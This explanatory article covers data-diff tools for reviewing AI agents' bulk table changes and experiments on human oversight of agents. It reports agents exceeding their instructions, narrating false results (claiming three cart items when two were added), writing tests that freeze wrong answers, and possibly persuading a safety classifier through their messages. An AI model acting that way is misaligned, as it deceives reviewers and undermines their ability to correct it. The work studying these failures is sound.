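Datafold released data-diff in June 2022 under the MIT license, which lets anyone use and modify the code (TDWI, *Datafold Launches Open Source Data-diff to Compare Tables of Any Size*). On 17 May 2024, the company stopped supporting it and Datafold's *Releases* page became read-only. Mezhanskiy (2024) explained in *Sunsetting open source data-diff* that Datafold had been maintaining two products with separate code and largely the same functions, and wanted to concentrate on the paid one.

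Reladiff had already been started by then. Its repository dates from January 2024, according to ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects. Reladiff leaves out data-diff's usage tracking and its integration with dbt, a popular tool for building tables from SQL queries. Development seems to have slowed, since version 0.6.0 was out by April 2025 and is still the latest release listed on PyPI, the standard index of Python packages.

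A community fork keeps the name data-diff and the dbt integration. It covers 13 database systems and lists its support for PostgreSQL, MySQL and DuckDB as ready for production. The install command in its instructions, `pip install data-diff`, installs Datafold's last release, 0.11.2, instead of the fork, because the name on PyPI still belongs to Datafold's package.

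## How dbt audit_helper counts changes by row and column

dbt builds database tables from SQL queries. Its users write a SELECT statement for each table, called a model, and dbt runs the statements and stores the results, as the company behind it explains in dbt Labs' *What is dbt?*. An agent that works with dbt usually edits a model instead of individual rows. One changed line in the model for the customers table can give thousands of customers a new country. dbt Labs warns that a small edit can alter a whole column even though every test passes, so reviewers need to see what it did to the data.

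dbt users mostly compare old and new tables when they rewrite a model and want the output to stay the same. *How to not lose your mind when auditing data* describes two such occasions. An analyst may be tidying the SQL of an existing model, or replacing a process outside dbt and needing to show a colleague that the new table is a "like-for-like replacement". According to Marcon, Dias and van Bellen, in *Audit_helper in dbt*, analysts used to count the rows or add up a column in each table, and two tables can agree on both while their values differ.

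audit_helper is a free dbt package that makes more thorough comparisons. It consists of macros, which are templates that generate SQL. Its authors designed it for rewrites, where any difference is a likely mistake. With an agent's bulk change, the company wants differences, so a reviewer has to read the same output another way.

### From column lists to single values

The macros compare any two tables in the same database, including the two copies from the previous section. Here A is customers_before and B is customers_agent.

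| Macro | What it compares | Result for the country codes |
|---|---|---|
| compare_relation_columns | Names, order and types of columns | No differences |
| compare_row_counts | Number of rows | 200,000 in each |
| quick_are_relations_identical | A hash of each table | False |
| compare_relations | Entire rows | 192,000 in both, 8,000 only in A, 8,000 only in B |
| compare_which_relation_columns_differ | Each column | Only country differs |
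| compare_column_values | One column, row by row | 192,000 matches, 8,000 mismatches |

*dbt-audit-helper Progressive Validation* recommends starting with the fastest checks. On a large table, comparing the column lists may take two seconds and a full row comparison 20 minutes. Starting with the columns also helps with diagnosis, because a difference there can make every later comparison unreliable. In the second part of *How to not lose your mind when auditing data*, a comparison of two tables with about 40 columns failed with a type mismatch error. The column list showed that customer_id was text in one table and a number in the other. The same check would show if an agent had turned the customer ids into text.

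The hash check is available only on Snowflake and BigQuery, according to *dbt-audit-helper Macro Reference*. It correctly returns "false" for the country code changes, but it would also return "false" if the agent had wiped every phone number. A variant that compares two queries is more useful because the reviewer can leave out the country column, as with checksums, and expect "true" for the remaining columns.

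compare_relations looks for each complete row of one table in the other. It prints this:

| in_a | in_b | count | percent_of_total |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 192,000 | 92.31 |
| true | false | 8,000 | 3.85 |
| false | true | 8,000 | 3.85 |

The agent changed 4% of the customers, but the output shows a match of only 92.31%. Each changed customer counts twice, once for the old row in A and once for the new row in B, so the total is 208,000:

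192,000 / (192,000 + 8,000 + 8,000) ≈ 92.31%

The tutorial by Marcon and colleagues describes two three-row tables that differ in one row as a 66.6% match, but the percentages in its sample output follow the formula above, which would give 50% for those tables.

These counts would be the same if the agent had deleted 8,000 customers and added 8,000 new ones. A newer macro, compare_and_classify_relation_rows, uses the primary key to distinguish the two cases. Here it would label 192,000 rows as identical and 8,000 as modified. By default, it also returns up to 20 sample rows for each label.

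compare_column_values goes into the most detail. It pairs the rows with an outer join on the primary key, gives each pair one of seven labels and counts the labels:

| Label | Rows | What they are in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match | 192,000 | 191,850 rows rightly left alone, 150 missed rows |
| Values do not match | 8,000 | 7,600 right codes, 360 Georgia errors, 40 scattered errors |
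| Both are null | 0 | |
| Value is null in A only | 0 | |
| Value is null in B only | 0 | |
| Missing from A | 0 | |
| Missing from B | 0 | |

audit_helper doesn't output the last column. Without it, the labels are misleading for a bulk change, because the 150 customers whose country still needs correcting count as perfect matches and the 7,600 correct changes are in the same category as the 400 wrong ones. The empty categories are easier to use. For example, if the agent had blanked every country it couldn't identify, those rows would appear under "Value is null in B only".

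Many tools summarize this comparison as a match rate, the share of paired rows whose value in a given column is the same before and after. The match rate for country is 96%. If the agent had also corrected the 150 rows it missed, the rate would be 95.9%. If the agent had given the 360 Georgia customers the right code, US, the rate would still be 96%, because it depends only on how many values changed.

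### Grouping the changes by old and new value

To see what the values changed to, the reviewer can run the transition-table query from the previous section on the same two tables. It also pairs the rows by key, but it groups the pairs by their old and new values instead of by label. Here are five lines of the result, with a last column that the reviewer would not see:

| old_country | new_country | n | Correct? |
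|---|---|---|---|
| Deutschland | DE | 1,420 | All |
| Georgia | GE | 360 | None |
| Guinea | GN | 22 | All but one customer, in Guinea-Bissau |
| Congo | CG | 9 | All but one customer, in Kinshasa |
| Austrlia | AT | 1 | No |

The Georgia error takes up one line near the top, and a reviewer who wonders about that line can look up a few cities. Scattered errors are harder to find, unless they produce an odd spelling such as "Austrlia", which gets its own line. The customer in Kinshasa is one of nine in a line that is otherwise right, and nothing in the line distinguishes that customer from the other eight. Checking a few rows from each line would probably miss the error too.

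The 150 missed rows don't appear, because the query has a WHERE line that removes every pair whose values are the same. If the reviewer deletes that line, the query also counts the unchanged values. This adds a line for each code already in use, perhaps 200 of them, along with lines such as these:

| old_country | new_country | n |
|---|---|---|
| Holland | NL | 310 |
| Holland | Holland | 62 |

The agent changed "Holland" to "NL" for 310 customers but left it unchanged for 62. A reviewer can see from this inconsistency that something went wrong, even without the official list of codes.

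Analysts already use audit_helper in a similar way. Folsom (2023), in *audit_helper vs data-diff for validating dbt model changes*, compared two versions of a table of organisations and found 81 conflicting values in the subscription plan column. The count didn't show how the values had changed, but two more queries showed that all 81 had been empty and were now "Individual". Folsom left the developer to decide whether this was acceptable. A transition table would have shown the change in one row, with the empty old value, the new value "Individual" and the count of 81.

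The method works for columns with few distinct values. Folsom also imagines a faulty edit that writes every first name twice, so that "Leo" becomes "LeoLeo". A transition table would need a line for each distinct name. The rule "every name is doubled" would be much shorter, and ChARLES, a system covered later, searches for rules of this kind.

### The summary that diffly prints

diffly is a Python library that compares two tables and prints much of this on one screen. Diffly's *Customizing the Summary* demonstrates it on two loads of supermarket sales with 12 transactions each. Two transactions are only in the old load and two only in the new one. Of the ten in both loads, six are equal and four differ in at least one column. Below these counts, diffly lists the match rate of every column, such as 100% for the product and 70% for the unit price.

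For the country codes, its row counts would be:

| diffly's count | Rows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Left only | 0 | 0% |
| Right only | 0 | 0% |
| Joined, equal | 192,000 | 96% |
| Joined, unequal | 8,000 | 4% |

The country column would have a match rate of 96% and the others 100%. A reviewer who compares figures from different tools needs to know that diffly counts each changed customer once, so its 96% represents the same change as the 92.31% from compare_relations.

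diffly can also print the most common changes in each column, which amounts to the top of a transition table. The user chooses how many. In the supermarket example, a limit of three is enough to show every changed price. Among a few hundred pairs of countries, it would leave out Georgia if three other spellings were more common, and the lines with a single row would be the last to appear under any limit.

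For numbers, diffly can add measures such as the average relative change. The unit price in the example has a match rate of 70% and an average relative change of 0.3. Since only 30% of the prices changed, the changed ones must have risen by 100% on average:

0.3 / 0.3 = 1

The list of changes shows that all three prices doubled, two from 0.75 to 1.5 and one from 5.4 to 10.8. This could be a systematic error or a real price rise, and nothing in the summary indicates which.

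### Tests on a pull request

Teams can run these comparisons automatically whenever someone opens a pull request. *dbt-audit-helper CI/CD Integration* builds a test on compare_all_columns, a macro that counts matches and conflicts for each column. The test fails if any values conflict, and a failure blocks the merge. This is a strong check for a rewrite, but the country code change fails it with 8,000 conflicts and would fail in the same way if all the new codes were right.

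The guide suggests three ways to handle a change that someone made on purpose, and each has a drawback here:

- The author can explain in the pull request why the test fails. The reviewer then has to judge the 8,000 differences without help from the test.
- The author can skip the test for that run. But this also removes the check on all the other columns.
- The author can allow some differences. A limit of 4% on every column would let the country codes through, but it would also let through 8,000 overwritten phone numbers.

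An extension of audit_helper by the consultancy Infinite Lambda uses fixed limits. A 100% match passes, a match of 99% or more produces a warning, and anything lower fails. Correct changes to country codes would therefore fail, while an agent that overwrote 500 phone numbers and changed nothing else would get only a warning.

Some teams avoid false alarms by running fewer comparisons. A developer who writes as its_my_hoppy runs a hash comparison only on pull requests with a certain label, because the result would be noise on the others. The insurer Ethos compares rows only in tables its engineers have marked. Running fewer comparisons works for rewrites, but it leaves reviewers without a test on the pull requests that change the most data.

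A more useful test checks for the expected difference. Paradime's *equality* (2026) describes a ready-made test that fails if any row differs between two tables, and users can limit it to certain columns. It should pass when applied to every column except country. For the country column, the reviewer can count the free-text values in the old table before the agent starts. That count would be close to 8,150, so a test that allows only changes within 50 of it would fail at 8,000 and point to the missed rows.

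Counts still can't expose the Georgia error. For that, the test needs the expected values. Suppose the company keeps a table called allowed_changes, with one line for each spelling and the code that should replace it. A dbt test is a query that searches for violations and passes if it finds none:

```sql
SELECT a.id, a.country AS old_country, b.country AS new_country
FROM customers_before a
JOIN customers_agent b ON b.id = a.id
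LEFT JOIN allowed_changes m ON m.old_country = a.country
WHERE b.country IS DISTINCT FROM COALESCE(m.new_country, a.country);
```

A customer whose old value is on the list must now have the listed code. Every other customer must still have their old value. If the list includes "Holland" but leaves out "Georgia" and "Congo" because they are ambiguous, the query returns the 62 customers who still have "Holland", all 360 Georgia customers and all nine Congo customers. It also returns "Austrlia" if the list pairs that spelling with AU. It misses the customer in Guinea-Bissau if someone put "Guinea" on the list without noticing that it is ambiguous too.

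A person has to check the list, but 300 spellings at five seconds each take 25 minutes, compared with 11 hours for the rows. The agent may not need to edit the rows at all, because once someone has approved the list, a single SQL command can apply the unambiguous changes without guessing. The agent would be more useful for drafting the list and finding the names that need a decision.

dbt Labs also offers a comparison that needs no code. According to dbt Labs' *Advanced CI*, it posts a summary of changed keys, rows and columns on the pull request. It needs a declared key or a uniqueness test to compare individual records. For each changed model it saves at most 100 sample records, or about one in 80 of the changed customers, and it keeps them for up to 30 days. If someone discovers the wrong codes after three months, the examples that the reviewer saw are gone. dbt Labs' *Compare changes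 during development* describes a version for the code editor, with which the author of a change can find mistakes before anyone else has to review them.

### Agents that run the diff themselves

AI agents can now write changes themselves. Datafold lets coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor run data diffs through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, and says they can use this to "validate their own work". dbt Labs has its own agent, dbt Wizard, which offers several levels of checking. According to dbt Labs' *Validating dbt changes with dbt Wizard*, only the "heavy" level includes a comparison with production, and at that level the agent first states what it expects to change. The default level builds the new tables and runs tests, but does not compare the new tables with the old ones.

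Self-checking should remove many errors where the result differs from what the agent intended, before a person sees the change. An agent that checks that no free text remains would find the 62 customers in "Holland" and correct them. It would also notice if its query had changed phone numbers by accident.

The Georgia error is different because the agent did what it intended. If it believes that "Georgia" always means the country, it will expect 360 changes to GE, and the diff will show 360. An agent can also build the mistake into a test. Noonan, in *Have dbt skills been bitter lesson'd?*, gave agents up to 12 tasks each on a dbt project about Formula 1. 12 of the 19 runs with Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models passed every check. The failures across all 22 runs included "a test that froze today's answers", presumably one that took the current output as correct. Such a test of the country codes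 would pass while the Georgia customers had GE and fail once someone corrected them.

dbt Labs suggests telling the agent not to weaken or remove a failing test. A firmer safeguard is to keep the tests and the list of allowed changes where the agent can't edit them.

A second agent can review the first one's diff. Buster publishes instructions for an agent that compares each pull request with production, looks for sudden jumps in row counts, new empty values and shifts in a column's distribution, and reports only unexpected differences. It might well notice that the country code GE had gained 360 customers in a company with few sales in the Caucasus. But if both agents run on the same model, they may both assume that "Georgia" means the country.

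Self-checking can also hide an agent's failed attempts from the reviewer. In Noonan's *No babysitting, not today*, dbt Wizard failed twice to write a measure of price volatility before it found a version that worked. Noonan saw only the final diff and was glad of the time saved. In a bulk change to data, though, the failed attempts may show where an ambiguous name caused trouble, which would help the reviewer decide which rows to check. By default, dbt Wizard still asks a person to accept or reject its file edits, but dbt Labs' *How dbt Wizard works* describes a setting that applies them automatically.

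A person can add information that the agent didn't have. dbt Labs' *Understanding a dbt project with dbt Wizard* lists unwritten business definitions among the things its agent can't reliably infer. A careful agent could correct the Georgia rows itself where the customers table includes a city, but where the address is blank, it may take someone who knows that the company has hardly any customers in the Caucasus. That person will be most useful if they see the line "Georgia → GE, 360 rows". If they see only a message that 8,000 country values are now in the standard format and all checks passed, they have no reason to mention what they know.

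## Experiments on whether people catch a wrong action before approving it

A reviewer can approve the change "Georgia → GE, 360 rows" without noticing the error, even if they know that the company has hardly any customers in the Caucasus. Several experiments in 2026 measured how often people stop an AI agent's wrong action or reject its wrong result. The experiments used commands, web searches, code and small spreadsheets, so their results apply to bulk data changes only by analogy.

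### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic. Its agent Claude Code can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace these prompts on most individual and team plans with "auto mode", in which a language model classifier decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the experiment as part of the case for the switch.

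Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands:

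| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall rate, probably because those commands looked harmless to people too.

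Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Among those who met it after 50 or more prompts, the rate was about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the late group, which could explain part of the drop.

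*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that if reviewers' attention does run out, asking them to approve more actions can make an agent less safe, because routine requests use up the attention needed for the dangerous one. It also reports that reviewers agreed only moderately on which of 125 agent actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

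In real use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's single permission prompts but 39% of its plans, which describe the work before the agent starts. This doesn't prove that people find more errors in plans, because most commands are routine and should be approved, while people can reject a plan over a matter of taste. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people to approve the rules before the agent applies them. The list of 300 spellings and their codes from the previous section is more like a plan than a stream of prompts.

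The experiment is a limited guide to data diffs. The testers had to recognise a command that was dangerous on its face, whereas the command that changes "Georgia" to GE looks like any other update. The classifier might be no better than a person at catching it. According to Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. So if the agent had looked up the customers' cities, the classifier would not have had that information, and the company's request for two-letter codes would seem to authorise the change.

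The setting was also artificial. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake, so the result is little evidence for or against DoltHub's argument that reviewers who take the blame provide quality control.

Anthropic was also arguing for its own product, and it does not report how often the classifier or the testers blocked safe commands in this experiment. The earlier article reports that a previous version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

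Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, looking for serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and the people who use auto mode may differ from those who don't.

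In another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants went through a simulated day of 18 agent actions. Those who had to approve actions one at a time let through 96 of the 238 that overstepped the agent's task. They stopped the other 60%, more than four times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

Despite its own results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Changing the records of 8,000 customers arguably qualifies. The advice makes sense if carefully reviewing one important change works much better than clicking to approve the fiftieth prompt, but the experiment did not measure careful reviews.

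### More evidence in the prompt

One reason people approve bad actions is that the prompt doesn't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A data diff remedies such uninformative prompts by showing the command's effect.

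Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much extra evidence helps. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only the request has no reason to refuse. The Georgia rows pose a similar problem when the diff leaves out the city.

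The 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
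| Same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding evidence. The last display contained the same facts as the log but also connected them, with a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with this display than with the log, but the difference could be chance, since the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Where the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each display.

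This supports putting the city next to the new code in a data diff, but it doesn't support showing everything about every row, because people took more than twice as long with the full log as with the short description.

### Microsoft Research's studies of finding errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies at Microsoft Research of how people judge the result after an agent has finished a task. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser and displays a long list of its steps with screenshots.

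In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks at once and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In the most common error, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three noticed. Similarly, when an agent guesses a country code, the guess looks like any other value in the table.

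The second study compared three kinds of summary of finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each kind was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A list of assumptions gives them something more specific to dispute, such as "Georgia means the country, not the US state" in the country-code example.

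For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the evidence in the agent's log. Each participant judged four answers with the new display and four with the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual results vary:

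g = correction for small samples × (new average − old average) / standard deviation

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, and the correction for a sample of this size is about 0.97:

g ≈ 0.97 × (230 − 271) / 62 ≈ −0.65

By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The sign gives only the direction, and a negative g here means people were faster.

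| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The intervals are wide because there were so few participants. The interval for speed includes zero, so the new display may not have saved any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

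The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that participants had rejected with the old display but accepted with the new one. Based on the published averages, they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Participants who missed these errors were more confident that the answers were right when they used the new display.

### Computed and narrated summaries

In the first Microsoft study, one participant asked the agent to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, then added garlic puffs and fries to the request. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

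The log was a narrated summary, the agent's own description of what it had done. A computed summary comes from the data itself, such as a count of the items in the cart. After a bulk change, an agent might report that all countries are now two-letter codes when a query on the branch would find 150 rows where they aren't. Reviewers should therefore get every count, rate and list of changes from a query that compares the two versions of the table, never from the agent's message.

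The checklist in the third Microsoft study also relied partly on the agent's own account of its work. The researchers wrote it by hand but followed the agent's log, so participants saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that such ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

Other designs keep the agent's account out of the decision. Hossain and colleagues built their consequence statements from a record of the commands the agent issued. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its classifier decides, so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. When Anthropic included the messages and the results of commands, the classifier got worse at catching agents that overstepped. Anthropic's classifier is a machine reviewer, and none of these experiments compared people given a computed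 summary with people given a narrated one.

A computed summary can be accurate and still mislead. A reviewer who sees a correct count of 360 rows changed from "Georgia" to GE may take its accuracy as a sign that the change is right. The program that computes a summary can also miss things. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed 7 of 120 violations and was inconclusive on another 6. The researchers call for a study that gives people deliberately wrong summaries and measures whether they notice.

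The agent's explanation is still useful for learning why it made a choice, as long as the reviewer tests it against the data.

### Checks that could not expose the error

People often check an agent's work with a test that doesn't catch the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 participants six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed a set of ready-made checks in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the checks. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

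Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Several tasks involved small sets of records. In one, the agent's code should have subtracted refunds from members' bills but ignored them, and 9 of 12 participants fixed the error. In another, the code listed the attendees for each class but left out people who had already checked in to a different class, and only 3 of 12 fixed it. The second error resembles missed rows in a data diff, because names were missing from the output but nothing shown in it was wrong. With only one task of each kind, the difference in how many participants fixed the errors could have other causes.

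Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest drop is between checking at all and checking something relevant. Many people reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code. Searching for leftover free text is the same kind of irrelevant check, because it always misses the Georgia error.

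Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time will have gone into the repair, so these figures don't show how much a longer review would help.

The study also suggests that an obvious mistake makes people more alert, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure (39% and 40%).

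### Planting known errors to measure reviewers

The share of errors that people caught varied widely between these experiments, and so did the number of errors they faced:

| Experiment | Errors per participant | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 among ordinary prompts | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 2 silent defects in 6 tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 in 12 requests | 45% |
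| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 4 in 8 answers | 54% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 7 in 18 actions | 60% |

Across these experiments, people caught the smallest share of errors where errors were rarest. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show that rarity alone caused this. But Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, which would make reviewers least attentive at companies whose agents are usually right.

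In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. A reviewer who misses too many could take a break, switch to other work or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on a similar practice in airport security, where software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

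For the country codes, the company could copy the agent's branch, replace 20 correct codes in the copy with wrong ones, and give the reviewer the copy's diff. It would later correct and merge the original branch, so no planted error could reach production.

The result would also help to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose the reviewer finds 8 of the 20 planted errors, or 40%, and 12 real scattered errors. If real errors are as hard to find as planted ones, the total number of real errors is about:

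12 / 0.4 = 30

About 18 errors would still be in the data. This estimate is uncertain because the reviewer's detection rate is based on only 20 cases, of which they caught 8. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 64%, which puts the total number of errors, including those already caught, between about 19 and 63.

It is harder to make planted errors resemble real ones. If the company never considered that "Georgia" could mean the US state, it won't plant that error, and a reviewer could find all 20 planted errors and still approve the 360 rows. Planted errors therefore measure a reviewer's attention much better than their knowledge. The company can also plant missed rows by changing some codes on the copy back to "Deutschland". If a reviewer who has only the diff finds none of these, the review procedure is at fault.

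Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge staff. They also mention Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reviewers under pressure to score well might learn to recognise planted rows, for instance by their later timestamps, and pay less attention to the rest.

Their article is a position paper and doesn't test whether canaries improve the review of an agent's work. A study by Dissanayake and colleagues provides a hint. Halfway through, participants learned how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of silent defects before this feedback and 51% after it. Every participant got the feedback, so the improvement may have come from feedback, practice or both.

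Planted errors are probably most useful for comparing review methods, with results pooled over many people and many changes. They are a poor way to grade one person on one diff, because a reviewer who finds 8 of 20 errors may be just as careful as one who finds 12.

### A trial with a large data diff

There seems to be no published experiment in which people review a data diff with thousands of changed rows. Meta has tested risk scores for choosing which changes people check, a separate question that a later section covers.

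*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment. The researchers built PISTA, a spreadsheet agent that pauses after each step and shows the formula it used and the cells it affected. Sixteen people used PISTA for one task and, for another, an agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. They completed about the same share of the work with both agents (53% and 50%), but noticed slightly more problems when using PISTA (2.12 per session, compared with 1.75). They also trusted PISTA more, and one participant "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work.

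An earlier version of the tool highlighted every cell that changed. Participants found this overwhelming and wanted to see how the agent had computed the values. This supports showing reviewers of a bulk change the rule the agent used as well as the changed rows, though the earlier version had only eight users.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part while the agent works, and that better review afterwards is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the whole batch as a diff. Neither group compared the two approaches on a large table.

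The country-code example could serve as the material for such a trial. The participants should be people who approve data changes in their jobs. Each would get the 200,000-row table with the agent's 8,000 changes and half an hour to decide whether to approve the merge. All of them could run queries, but chance would determine which display they started from:

- the row-level diff
- a transition table
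- a transition table with a few example rows for each line, including the city
- the agent's own written summary

The researchers would record separately whether participants found the Georgia error, how many of the 40 scattered errors they found, and whether they noticed that rows were missing. Some participants should get a version without any errors, because otherwise a display that makes people reject everything would look like the best one. Participants would also rate their confidence, to test whether a tidy summary makes people more confident when they are wrong, as the new display seems to have done in Microsoft's third study.

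The trial would need to be larger than most of those so far. Suppose 40% of participants find the Georgia error with one display and 60% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each display needs about this many people:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.2² ≈ 94

Four displays would take about 380 people, compared with the 80 in Hossain and colleagues' study and the 1,053 in Anthropic's.

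A single session can't show how attention changes over time, so a smaller group could review 20 changes over several weeks, with serious errors in only one or two of them. For another change, the agent's summary could falsely state, for instance, that no free text remains. This would be the test of wrong summaries that Hossain and colleagues ask for.

The trial could also separate the effect of the display from the effect of what the reviewer knows. Half the participants would first read one extra sentence saying that the company sells mainly in the United States. If that sentence helped more people find the Georgia error than any of the displays did, companies would gain more from choosing reviewers who know the customers than from redesigning the diff.

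## How ChARLES describes thousands of changes as a few rules

If an agent recalculates 7,000 bonuses, almost every pair of old and new values may be unique, which would make a transition table about as long as the diff. ChARLES, a research prototype, compares two versions of a table and looks for the rules behind such a change. It states each rule in the form "if this condition holds, the value changed by this formula".

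### Nine bonuses and three rules

*ChARLES* (He, Meliou and Fariha, 2024) introduces its system with the example of a company with nine employees. Each bonus was 10% of salary in 2016, but in 2017 the company began to reward education and long service.

| Employee | Degree | Years of service, 2016 | Bonus 2016 | Bonus 2017 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anne | PhD | 2 | $23,000 | $25,150 | 9.3% |
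| Bob | PhD | 3 | $25,000 | $27,250 | 9.0% |
| Frank | PhD | 1 | $21,000 | $23,050 | 9.8% |
| Amber | MS | 5 | $16,000 | $17,440 | 9.0% |
| Tom | MS | 4 | $15,000 | $16,400 | 9.3% |
| Lucy | MS | 4 | $15,000 | $16,400 | 9.3% |
| Allen | MS | 1 | $13,000 | $13,790 | 6.1% |
| Cathy | BS | 2 | $11,000 | $11,000 | 0% |
| James | BS | 3 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 0% |

Three rules account for every new value:

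- Employees with a PhD get 5% more than last year, plus $1,000. For Anne, that is 23,000 × 1.05 + 1,000 = 25,150.
- Employees with an MS and at least three years of service get 4% more, plus $800. For Tom, that is 15,000 × 1.04 + 800 = 16,400.
- Employees with an MS and less service get 3% more, plus $400. For Allen, that is 13,000 × 1.03 + 400 = 13,790.

Cathy and James have a BS, so no rule applies and their bonuses stay the same.

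He et al. contrast these rules with a shorter summary, that everyone gets about 6% more. This summary is easy to read but true only of Allen. Six people got at least 9%, and two got nothing. The original table's caption is also inaccurate, because it gives the increase as 8–10%, which leaves out Allen.

### How ChARLES finds the rules

The user chooses a numeric column to explain, here the bonus. ChARLES suggests columns for the conditions (education, service and gender) and for the formulas (last year's bonus and salary). The 2024 version then works in four steps:

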